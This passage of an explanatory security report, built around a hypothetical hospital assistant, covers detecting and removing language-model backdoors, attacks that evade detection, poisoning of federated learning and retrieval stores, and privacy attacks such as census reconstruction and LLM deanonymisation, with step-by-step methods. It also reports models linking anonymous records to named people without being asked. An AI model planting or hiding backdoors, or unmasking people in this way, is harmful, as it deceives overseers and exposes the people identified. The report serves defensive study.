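Suppose a common word has a result of 12 in the suspect and averages 11 in clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 2. Its score is 0.5. A rare word that has a result of 6 in the suspect and averages 2 in clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, scores 8 and so ranks higher.

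Khilar counted 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models, and the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all of them. The method still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the first six layers untrained.

The method failed when the attacker knew the formula. Khilar added a penalty to training that discouraged the trigger from producing a high score. The method then found neither of the two triggers tested at any of four penalty strengths, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same. The trigger still ranked first at one or more individual places in every penalised model. Reporting the top token from each place would have found the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

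Another attack left the first 13 layers untrained and then altered them with either random noise or changes taken from a clean model. The method did not find the trigger in any of the 16 models altered this way. With random noise, all eight backdoors kept working.

None of the models had more than about 500 million parameters, so the results may not apply to the hospital's much larger model. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score for separating poisoned models from clean ones fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing scores 0.5).

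### How often a flag is right

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%, the usual 95% upper limit. At that rate, it would flag none of 13 independent clean models about 5% of the time. Khilar's detection test flagged none of its six clean models after an adjustment, which by the same calculation is compatible with a rate of up to 39%.

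This uncertainty matters most when poisoned models are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models on a download site contain a backdoor. Nobody knows the real share. If the scanner detects 88% of them, as it did for fixed answers, it correctly flags 88. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
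| 20.6% | About 2,040 | 4% |
| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 47% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 90% |

The top row is the worst case consistent with the test results, and the real rate may be much lower. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%, the researchers would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm.

When this scanner flags a model, it also provides a candidate trigger, which makes the flag easier to check. The hospital could try the phrase on new questions and read the answers. If the phrase reliably makes the assistant give dangerous advice, the model has a serious problem whether or not anyone planted the trigger. In the clean model that came close to the threshold, the phrase was about training to become a biologist and only made the answers resemble one another. A person reading those answers might have quickly dismissed such an alarm.

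### Removing a backdoor

Training a flagged model further on good behaviour doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. The backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted in Sleeper Agents (2024) survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains the model not to repeat it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, adversarial training even made them harder to detect. Some backdoors fade under clean training, as the experiments with DPO showed, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether a flagged model's backdoor has faded.

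Newer methods try to disable the part of the model responsible for a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning, which deletes parts of the network, hoping that a backdoor occupies less of it than general ability does. Removing half of the attention components cut the success rate of attacks on refusals from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another kind of component cut it to 7%. The models kept only about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Deleting half of the weights across the model cut the success rate to 2% but lowered the MMLU score to about 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

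Pruning worked less well on backdoors that made answers negative. Removing half the components reduced their success from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general ability. With 90% removed, the measured success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, even though the models could no longer answer MMLU questions better than chance. The hospital could not use a model damaged this badly.

Suppressing particular activations is more selective. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoored models with clean versions and found five features shared by several backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced attack success by 96% for a backdoor that mislabelled the sentiment of text, by 79% for one that gave harmful advice when the prompt named a particular country, and by 44% for one that caused refusals.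 It had no effect on a backdoor that locked the model behind a password. Suppressing another feature eliminated the refusals but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also aims to remove unknown backdoors through mechanisms that different backdoors share.

A sign of a backdoor may not be part of what makes it work. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified features that separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly, but some of them did not control the planted behaviour. After Khilar restored every weight the scan had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

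A repaired model needs new tests with variants of the trigger, to check whether the backdoor remains, and with ordinary questions, to check whether the repair damaged the model. If the backdoor came from the hospital's own training examples, rebuilding the model from clean data may be safer than trying to remove the backdoor.

### What a clean scan allows a reviewer to conclude

A clean scan is evidence against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner has detected in tests. Suppose again that 1% of models are poisoned and the scanner detects 88% of them. A model that passes then has a 0.12% to 0.15% chance of being poisoned, depending on the false positive rate. But if half of the poisoned models have triggers or behaviours that the scanner can't detect at all, and it detects 88% of the rest, the chance is still about 0.6% to 0.7%. An attacker who has read about the scanner has good reason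 to choose a backdoor that it can't detect.

No scanner can completely rule out a backdoor planted by the hospital's supplier. Khilar cites cryptographic research showing that, for some kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Those proofs don't cover an outsider who can only add poisoned training examples.

If the hospital runs Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on its assistant and finds nothing, the reviewer can record that the scanner found no short, fixed phrase that made the answers much more uniform. The record should include the hash of the model file and the date of the scan. The reviewer can't conclude that the assistant has no backdoor, or that nobody has tampered with its advice on a particular drug. The result no longer applies after the next monthly retraining, which produces a different model.

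## Protecting data that keeps arriving after launch

The hospital can clean its 50,000 training examples once, but users send new ratings every month, so someone who wants to poison the assistant can try repeatedly. After each retraining, they can ask a few questions to see whether the last attempt worked, then adjust the next one. They can also poison the data gradually. If the hospital checks each month's data against the month before, a small dishonest change in May becomes part of the standard for June.

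A team can protect each update in this order:

1. Limit how much any one account can contribute.
2. Hold new data back for a while before training on it.
3. Test the updated model on fixed questions that outsiders can't influence.
4. Release the update to a small share of users.
5. Keep earlier versions ready to restore.

### A cap on each account's ratings

Suppose 350 honest users give the hospital 1,900 ratings in a month. Fifty enthusiasts give 20 each, and the other 300 users give 900 in total, with none giving more than five. One attacker adds 100 dishonest ratings. The table shows what happens if the hospital accepts at most five ratings per account.

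| | No cap | Cap of five |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings accepted | 1,900 | 1,150 |
| Ratings accepted from the attacker's account | 100 | 5 |
| Attacker's share | 5% | 0.4% |
| Accounts needed to reach 5% | 1 | 13 |

The table uses 5% because that was roughly the share Rando and Tramèr's backdoor needed.

The cap also throws away 750 honest ratings, all from the most active users. The hospital could limit the attacker just as much by keeping every rating but reducing its weight, so that an enthusiast's 20 ratings count as five in total.

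A monthly cap is weaker when the attacker targets one subject. If only 15 honest users rate answers about a certain drug, five ratings from one account make up a quarter of the total. Allowing one rating per account per drug would reduce this to about 6%. The hospital might keep out fake accounts by accepting ratings only from staff logins and registered patients.

### Delay, a fixed test and a gradual release

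Waiting before training on new data gives staff time to notice an attack before the model learns from it. If the June retraining uses April's ratings, a hospital that closes an abusive account in May can delete that account's ratings before retraining. The delay achieves little if nobody examines the ratings in the meantime, and it postpones honest corrections.

After retraining the assistant, the hospital can test it on 1,000 questions whose answers its pharmacists have approved. It should compare the score with the launch version's, because a comparison with last month's version can miss a slow decline. Suppose the assistant's score drops by half a percentage point every month, and the hospital rejects any update that scores more than one point below the version it is compared with. If the hospital compares each update with the previous month's version, it will accept every one, and the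 score will fall six points in a year. If it uses the launch version instead, it will reject the third update, which scores 1.5 points lower.

The test questions must stay out of the training data and out of users' sight, because an attacker who knows them can poison the model without changing its answers to them. Pharmacists also have to revise the expected answers when guidelines change.

An update that passes can go to 5% of users while everyone else keeps the old version. Staff can then compare complaints about the two versions and count how often pharmacists correct each one. This limits the harm from visible faults, but a backdoor would stay hidden unless someone used its trigger during the trial.

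If a fault appears, the hospital can quickly switch back to an earlier model if it has kept that model's file and a list of the ratings used to train it. After a slow attack, last month's version may already have been trained on some of the poisoned ratings, so the hospital should keep the launch version and several later ones.

### A firewall that learns from live traffic

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website. Most of these firewalls look for signs of known attacks. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that instead learns what each field in a form normally contains and blocks everything else. For a username, it might learn to accept only letters and digits. If malicious requests containing quotation marks get into the traffic it learns from, the resulting rule may accept quotation marks and attacks that need them.

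The experimenters first let the system learn without protection. They used 990 legitimate records for a login field and added malicious ones, which they assumed had already passed the existing firewall. With no poison, the learned rule blocked all ten test attacks. With 0.2% poison, or about two records, it let through 17% of the attacks on average. About five records raised this to half, and at 1% all ten attacks got through. In a pilot test, rules that admitted every attack still accepted all 200 legitimate usernames, so ordinary users would have noticed nothing and a trial release would probably not have revealed the problem.

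WAPP then filters the traffic before learning from it, using up to seven signals:

- It drops requests that the existing firewall flagged, and ignores sources with repeated flags.
- It drops requests that the website did not process successfully.
- It waits for at least 50 observations of a field.
- It requires those observations to come from at least 50 internet addresses.
- It requires them to span at least 12 hours.
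- It can cap the number of requests from each address.
- It allows a special character only if at least 90% of the values contain it.

On a dataset with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records, the unfiltered system wrote 11 rules. Eight of them (73%) let through at least one attack, and 35% of all the test attacks succeeded. With all seven signals, 11% of the rules let through at least one attack, and 9% of the attacks succeeded. The paper's resilience score, which is one minus the harmonic mean of these two percentages, rose from 53% to 90%. An older method of profiling web requests scored 62%.

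Forty of the 116 poisoned records survived the filter. Much of the protection came from the 90% rule, which limits what surviving records can change. It was the only signal whose removal lowered the score. The cap per address made no difference at the amount of poison tested, but a cap could still help the hospital, where a single account might supply all the dishonest ratings.

Another test simulated an attacker who spread requests over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours. These requests met the address and time conditions, but the attacker's chosen character never appeared in more than half of the values, so the 90% rule kept it out.

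That rule also blocks honest users. With the default settings, no test attack succeeded at poison levels up to 10%, but the system rejected 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in a free-text field. In a later test with 43 usernames, lowering the threshold from 90% to 10% ended the false alarms and still blocked all 13 attacks. But an attacker who can get a character into half of the values would pass a 10% threshold.

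Before enforcing a rule, WAPP therefore replays legitimate and malicious requests against it. One rule with a high score for supporting evidence rejected 28 of the 43 usernames, so the amount of data behind a rule was a poor guide to whether it was usable. These tests all used three controlled applications, and results on a busy public website could differ.

### Misleading accuracy scores and alarms

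A fixed test can be falsely reassuring if most of its questions are of one kind. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested five models that learn continuously from the network traffic of connected devices. When 40% of the training samples had wrong labels, one model's accuracy fell from 90% to 19% and another's from 94% to 29%.

Two other models scored exactly 94.2% both with and without the wrong labels, but they were probably not robust. A model that gave every sample the most common label would get the same score if that label applied to 94.2% of the test samples, and the reported precision figures fit this explanation. Similarly, if 94% of the hospital's test questions were about visiting hours and other routine matters, the assistant could get every dose wrong and still score 94%, so the hospital should score drug questions separately.

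These experiments used adversarial training as the defence, adding samples altered by the same kind of attack to each training batch. It helped in some cases, but with no poisoning it cut one model's accuracy from 94% to 11%. With the same defence, that model reached 91% when all the original labels were wrong. A team can't count on all its labels being wrong, so it should measure how a defence affects accuracy when the training data is clean before using it.

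Nwokoye and colleagues also used drift detectors, which raise an alarm when a model's pattern of errors changes. For one model, the most sensitive detector raised 13 alarms both when the labels were clean and when 40% were wrong. For another, the number rose from none to 15. They report that no alarm coincided with a mislabelled sample, but this result is hard to interpret because when every label is wrong, any alarm during training must coincide with a mislabelled sample. An alarm is a reason to examine recent data, but an ordinary change in what users ask can also set one off.

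### Learning from users' devices

In federated learning, the training data stays on users' devices. Each round of training has three steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to a selection of devices.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back the changes to the parameters, called an update.
3. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

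Google's phone keyboard learns to predict the next word through federated learning, in which each phone trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a server. The server therefore can't filter individual examples, and a hostile participant can train on false data or invent an update.

With plain averaging, a single device can shift the result by any amount. If five devices propose changes of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 5.00 to one parameter, and the last comes from an attacker, the average is 1.09. The median, or middle value, is 0.12. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives 0.12. The server repeats the calculation for every parameter.

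Without the attacker, the median and the trimmed mean would both be 0.115, so the attacker still moves the result by 0.005. If the attacker did this for 1,000 rounds and honest training corrected none of it, the total shift would be 5.

Norm bounding takes less computation. The server measures the overall size of each update and shrinks any that exceeds a limit. If the limit is 2, it multiplies an update of size 50 by 0.04. Like the hospital's cap, this limits each participant's influence without the server having to decide who is dishonest.

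#### The dispute over realistic attacks

Much early research on these defences assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, considered this unrealistic because even 25% of an app's billion installations would be 250 million phones. They argued that an attacker who can only feed false data to devices might reach 0.1% of them, and one who has to break into devices and write the updates might reach 0.01%. They studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors.

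At those levels, even plain averaging was fairly robust. On CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset also used in the filtering experiments, false data reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and invented updates reduced it to 82.9%. The server selects only a small fraction of devices in each round, so many rounds include no compromised device. With robust methods such as norm bounding or a trimmed mean, attacks usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when the attacker controlled 1% of devices. Limiting how much data each device could contribute was also an effective defence against false data.

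However, Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. To get that accuracy, an operator would need to save copies of the model during training and use a trusted test set to identify the best one.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) agree in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that breaking into large numbers of genuine phones is too expensive, but point out that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop. Their attack randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, then keeps pushing in that direction. If the shared model hasn't moved as intended over the last 50 rounds, the fake devices send smaller updates, which are more likely to get past defences.

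With 240 fake devices alongside 1,200 genuine ones, the attack made the model about as bad as random guessing, or worse, in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and training method. On handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 5% to 86% with the median and from 2% to 89% with a trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, 60 fake devices defeated six of the eight defences tested.

When Shejwalkar and colleagues ran slow poisoning for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices compromised, the trimmed mean was unaffected and norm bounding lost less than five percentage points. This is compatible with the results above, because 60 fake devices per 1,200 genuine ones is a far larger share than 0.1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts, so the main disagreement is about how easily an attacker can add devices, which depends on the service. *BadSampler* (2024) has since tested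 a new attack under the production limits they proposed.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, repeated published attacks under more realistic conditions, with devices that differed in data, speed and connections. Several attacks became unreliable or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. Some had assumed that a fixed number of hostile devices would take part in every round. If the server picks 10 of 100 devices at random for each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four are picked, according to the paper.

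This supports the view that laboratory tests overstate the danger, but it doesn't show that operators are well protected. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 have no stated defence against poisoning.

Some platforms protect the data behind each device's update with secure aggregation, which reveals only the combined update to the server. The server then can't easily calculate the median of the individual updates or reject a suspicious one, so this protection against leakage can make poisoning harder to stop.

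The figures for phones don't apply if the hospital group trains a model with nine other groups. Shejwalkar and colleagues found false data from individual patients or customers completely ineffective when large organisations train together, even with plain averaging. They also consider invented updates unlikely, because the participants have contracts and professionally maintained systems. But an attacker who did break into one group's systems would control a tenth of the participants.

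### Planted documents and memories

Planted documents alter answers without any training, and deleting them stops that direct effect. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also covers content planted in memory, such as the notes kept by an agent (an assistant that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions). A planted note can influence the agent long after the conversation that produced it.

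PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues (2025), uses documents with two parts. One part resembles the target question so that the software will retrieve the document, and the other supports the attacker's answer. *TRIS* (2026) reports that five such documents per question gave an attack success rate above 90%. Five documents would be 0.0025% of the hospital's store of 200,000. A large store offers little protection, because the planted documents only have to rank highly for one question. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack limited to one document per question.

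The TrustRAG defence groups retrieved documents by the similarity of their embeddings and removes suspicious groups. This can catch planted documents because those written to answer the same question tend to resemble one another. But *CamoDocs* (2026) found that this kind of filtering also removes useful evidence, which does the most harm when the model hasn't learned the answer in training. The paper's attack avoids copying the question, mixes harmless passages with false ones and makes the planted documents less alike. It succeeded against seven defences, on three open-weight and two proprietary models.

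*RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that defences that examine only the text have a basic weakness, because the attacker wrote that text and can make it relevant, fluent and plausible. The hospital also has information that an outsider can't write, such as which documents its pharmacists have approved. It could answer questions about doses only from those documents and use suppliers' leaflets only for matters such as storage and delivery. This wouldn't stop a false statement in an approved document.

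After deleting a planted document, the hospital should delete any notes the assistant made from it and exclude from the next retraining any ratings of answers that relied on the document. This requires a record of which documents contributed to each answer and note.

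## How harmless outputs add up to a disclosure

A hospital that keeps poisoned data out of its assistant can still disclose sensitive information through the assistant's answers and the hospital's published statistics. Sometimes an attacker can uncover a secret just by subtracting one number from another. Other attacks combine billions of published counts, or match details from a conversation with information already on the web.

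### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose the hospital group publishes the average salary of a ten-person team, which is 50,000. One member leaves, nobody else's pay changes, and the next published average is 48,000. The ten salaries added up to 500,000 and the remaining nine add up to 432,000. Subtracting one total from the other, which statisticians call differencing, reveals that the person who left earned 68,000.

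A minimum group size, a rule that suppresses any statistic based on fewer than a set number of people, would not prevent this. With a minimum of five, the hospital could publish both averages, because the groups have ten and nine members, even though they differ by only one person.

Rounding helps somewhat. If the hospital rounded both averages to the nearest 1,000, the attacker could conclude only that the salary was between 58,500 and 77,500. But every further average that includes the same person may narrow that range.

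### Asking the same question a thousand times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If each answer reveals a secret with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it appears at least once in n answers is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of disclosing sensitive information, the chance of at least one disclosure is 63% after 1,000 answers and 95% after 3,000. A tester who asked the same question 100 times would see no disclosure about 90% of the time and could easily conclude that the assistant was safe.

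If each account is limited to 20 questions, an attacker with 50 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts. A filter that catches 99% of the revealing answers lowers the chance of a disclosure over 1,000 attempts to about 1%, but after 100,000 attempts the chance is back to 63%. The attacker also has to recognise the secret among all the other answers, which is easy for a password in a known format and much harder for a plausible diagnosis. The same formula applies to training-data extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data.

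### Rebuilding a dataset from approximate answers

Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that someone who gets enough sufficiently accurate answers about a dataset can recover nearly all of it. In the simplest version, the dataset contains one secret yes or no for each person, such as whether a patient has HIV. The attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes", and every answer may be wrong by up to E. The attack has two steps:

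1. Collect an answer for every possible group.
2. Find any list of yeses and noes that agrees with every answer to within E.

The list can be wrong about at most 4E people. Let k be the number of people whose true value is "yes" but who are marked "no" on the attacker's list. The true count of "yes" values in this group is k, while the list gives 0. The answer the attacker received was within E of both numbers, so k can't exceed 2E. The same limit applies to people with the opposite mistake, which makes at most 4E in total. With 1,000 patients and answers that are off by at most five, the attacker gets at least 980 patients right.

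Nobody could ask about every possible group drawn from 1,000 patients, because there are 2^1000 of them. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that asking about far fewer groups, chosen at random, is enough if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is about 32 here. Errors this small therefore offer little protection once someone has many answers.

#### The 2010 US census

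The US Census Bureau tested reconstruction on its own data. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, most of them in tables that went down to individual census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. Some blocks had a single resident. The Bureau assumed that tables were safer than individual records, so it applied much stricter rules to the records, releasing only a 10% sample and identifying no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

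*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption was wrong. The researchers, most of them current or former Census Bureau employees, used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to rebuild a record of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had only one resident. One table shows that the resident was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Combining the tables produces a complete record that no single table contains.

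For larger blocks, the researchers turned each published count into an equation. For example, if a table shows one man aged 30 to 34, exactly one rebuilt record must fit that description. Software then searched for a set of records that satisfied all the equations. The tables supplied about five billion independent statistics on the 309 million people in inhabited areas, or roughly 16 per person.

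The researchers also calculated how much any two solutions could differ. With ages sorted into 38 groups, 70% of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one possible solution. Anyone can repeat the calculation with public data, so an attacker would know which records were certain to match the Bureau's confidential file. When the researchers left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people whose records were certain fell to 83 million. Publishing those two sets therefore exposed another 14 million people, although both contained only counts by race.

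#### What the critics dispute

The rebuilt records have no names. To add them, an attacker needs another source that lists people's names, addresses, sexes and ages. The Bureau had earlier estimated that an attacker with a list as accurate as the census itself would find 238 million apparent matches. About 180 million of these, or 58% of the population, would be correct, according to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

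Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that many different reconstructions fit the same tables. In one Wyoming census tract, he found 13 non-Hispanic black men aged 25 to 29, spread over nine blocks. The tables give their exact ages only for the tract, and there are 308,880 ways to assign those ages to the 13 men. He then made ten reconstructions of all 338 men in that age group and matched each reconstruction to an invented list of names. On average, two reconstructions gave a record the same name only 16% of the time.

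This objection is sound for exact ages, but it doesn't undermine the finding about the 97 million. With the 38 age groups, everyone from 25 to 29 falls in the same group, so all 308,880 assignments count as the same solution.

Other critics argue that many of the matches could be guesswork. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, compared the Bureau's results with a random simulation. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* points out that anyone can guess a person's race by choosing the majority race in their block, and describes this as an ordinary inference that census data should allow, not an attack.

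Abowd and colleagues looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination in their block, so guessing that combination would be wrong for all of them. In the blocks with a single solution, the attack inferred the correct race and ethnicity for 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. This is much better evidence of a leak than the total of 180 million, which includes many people for whom a guess would have been right.

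Even a perfect reconstruction reproduces a file that the Bureau had already altered by swapping some households between areas. The researchers conclude that the swapping and the tables together did not protect people enough. The more useful lesson for the hospital is that a new table can expose people even when it looks harmless, because its effect depends on every table already published.

### Linking scattered facts to a person

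Linkage joins facts from different places to identify someone or learn something new about them. It can work even when each fact is common, as long as few people share all of them. Suppose the hospital group has 8,000 employees. Of these, 1 in 20 works in radiology, 1 in 10 joined this year, and 1 in 40 lives in a certain village. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of employees with all three is 8,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/40 = 1.

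*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's finding that a postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population. It also cites the Netflix attack by Narayanan and Shmatikov, who matched anonymous film ratings to public profiles on IMDb.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with language models. They gave each model the records of 1,000 anonymous users and a few ratings from one of them. To imitate imperfect knowledge, they changed half of the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. With two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right user 79% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 4.5 and 56% to 60% for the original method. With eight ratings, GPT-5 was right 99% of the time and Claude 4.5 was right 97% of the time.

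An attacker may want to learn a fact about a person rather than their name. In attribute inference, the attacker deduces an undisclosed fact from outputs and known facts. The colleague who combined two answers and suspected that a nurse had tuberculosis did this. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could do the same with ordinary online posts. Lermen and colleagues report that the models inferred locations, occupations and incomes with high accuracy. A post can reveal a city without naming it, for example by complaining about a junction that only local drivers know.

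#### From a pseudonym to a name

Lermen and colleagues then tested whether models could identify the person behind an account. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each user's posts to a model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 of them (67%). When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

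To attack many accounts at once, the researchers built a system with four steps:

1. A language model extracts identifying details from a person's posts.
2. Software converts the details into embeddings and finds the most similar profiles in a large collection.
3. A stronger model compares the best candidates and chooses one or none.
4. A confidence score determines whether the system reports the match.

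The system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the ones that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. It found 45% of the matching accounts when the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the reported matches were correct. A version of the older Netflix method found 0.1%.

The system found more matches when it had more facts to compare. In another test, the researchers matched people's comments in one Reddit film forum with their comments in others. When a person had mentioned only one film in both places, the system found the match 3% of the time. With ten or more films in common, it found the match 48% of the time. In both cases, 90% of the matches it reported were correct. Remarks that reveal little individually can therefore identify a person when enough of them accumulate over the years.

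The researchers acknowledge that these success rates may be higher than they would be for people who try to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had published their own names, so they had less reason to be careful about what else they posted.

#### Removing names from a transcript

The hospital might want to share transcripts of its assistant's conversations after removing the names. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how much protection that gives. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews about people's work, each based on public facts about a real person, and redacted the direct identifiers. The five most successful model configurations each identified 47% to 48% of the people.

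Without web search, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training, so turning off an assistant's web access would remove only part of the risk.

Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 transcripts in which at least one configuration had identified the person. Software that masks names, places and organisations reduced average accuracy only from 75% to 62%, and at least one configuration still identified the person in 85% of the transcripts. A description of someone's job, project and dates can identify them even if it contains no names. Replacing true details with false ones lowered average accuracy to 34%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details could also make a medical transcript useless or dangerous.

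Telling the models not to identify anyone reduced average accuracy to 22%, partly because they left out names they had found. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named nobody, although its searches had retrieved the person's name for 62% of the transcripts. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can also leave the instruction out.

The people in this test were unusually easy to find, because all of them had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. In a separate study of 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, Wen and Li found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks, though they could not confirm the identities. The risk was higher for people who described published work. Lermen and colleagues judged that their system had correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists in the same collection who had discussed their past research. Most of the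 hospital's patients would probably be harder to find than these scientists, but one who mentions a rare disease and a local fundraising campaign might not be.

Linkage can also happen when nobody asks for it. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of anonymous and named records and an ordinary analysis task. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. At the hospital, an employee who asks a model to compare an anonymous staff survey with a list of training courses could receive names along with the analysis.

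### Classification by compilation and the mosaic effect

US Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that qualifies for classification and is not already apparent from the individual items. For example, a list of delivery dates and a list of fuel orders might each be unclassified but together reveal when a military unit will move.

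Under this rule, an official can protect a compilation after recognising the danger, but the danger is hard to recognise because the official has to compare each document with everything already public. The official also cannot take back anything released earlier.

*Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) describes a 1987 message to Colin Powell that the US government released twice with different parts blacked out. One version showed that the discussion had turned to restructuring Egypt's debt. The other hid the references to Egypt but showed a question about whether two aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. A few years earlier, a newspaper had reported that Egypt had just let a nuclear-powered US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. A reader with all three pieces can infer that the United States was considering debt relief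 to help secure passage for such ships.

To study how well redaction prevents this kind of inference, Rollings and Oard used 4,000 questions that normally require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and treated each answer as a secret. Nine paragraphs represented public information, and a tenth represented a document under review. They deleted one sentence at a time from the tenth paragraph and checked whether a model could still work out the answer.

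The strongest model answered 2,722 questions correctly before any deletions. For 2,083 of these, no single deletion made its answer wrong. In some cases the public paragraphs may have been enough. In others, the model may have been able to answer without the text, or more than one sentence may have contained the answer.

Deleting the right sentence would have stopped the model on the other 639 questions, but the right sentence varied from model to model. The deletions that Rollings and Oard chose because they worked against GPT-4o stopped the strongest model on only 285 of the 639. A reviewer who checks a redacted document with one model therefore learns little about what another could infer. The experiment used simple facts and deleted only one sentence at a time, so it can't show how well careful redaction of a real file would work.

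Models can also reconstruct redacted text directly. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) describes a system that searches background documents for relevant passages and uses them to guess the masked text. In tests on biographies, court rulings and clinical notes, it recovered up to 80% of the masked passages. It was more accurate with more background information, so the redacted text in a hospital letter may become easier to recover as other documents about the same patient appear.

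### Attacks by where the secret lies

The numbers of outputs in the table below come from the examples in this section and are not minimum requirements.

| Where the secret lies | Attack | What the attacker must know | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Membership inference | The record that may have been in the training data | Depends on the method and on what the system reveals with each answer |
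| Training data | Extraction by repeated sampling | A question that sometimes produces the secret, and how to recognise it | About 3,000 for a 95% chance, if one answer in 1,000 contains it |
| Documents or conversation | Attribute inference | Who the person is, and some facts about them | Two in the tuberculosis example |
| Documents or conversation | Linkage to a name | Where to find public information about possible matches | Sometimes one transcript; more facts make it easier |
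| Documents or conversation | Comparing redacted versions | Related public facts | Two versions of the 1987 message |
| Published statistics | Differencing | Who is in one group but not the other | Two |
| Published statistics | Reconstruction | How the published counts relate to individual records | About 16 independent statistics per person in the 2010 census |
| Published statistics | Naming the reconstructed records | Names, addresses, sexes and ages from another source | The reconstructed records and the other source |

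## Protecting secrets in the training data

Suppose some of the hospital's 50,000 training examples contain details that staff copied from letters about patients. After training, those details may remain in the model's parameters, where the access rules on the original letters do not protect them. An attacker may try membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data, or training-data extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the record.

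### Membership inference

Learning that a person's record was in a training set can reveal their diagnosis if everyone in that set has the same disease. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained only on cancer patients' data to predict whether a treatment will work.

The attack works because models are often slightly more confident about records they have already seen:

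1. Obtain the person's record, such as a chest X-ray.
2. Submit it to the model and note how confident the prediction is.
3. Train or download similar models, called reference models, ideally some that learned from the record and some that didn't.
4. Work out how confident each kind of model usually is about this record.
5. Decide which kind the target model resembles more.

An older version of the attack needs more than 100 reference models, but a newer one runs on an ordinary computer and needs only one or two, which an attacker may be able to download.

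Researchers often measure success by the AUC, or area under the curve. For a single record, this is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the confidence values follow normal distributions after a standard transformation, then:

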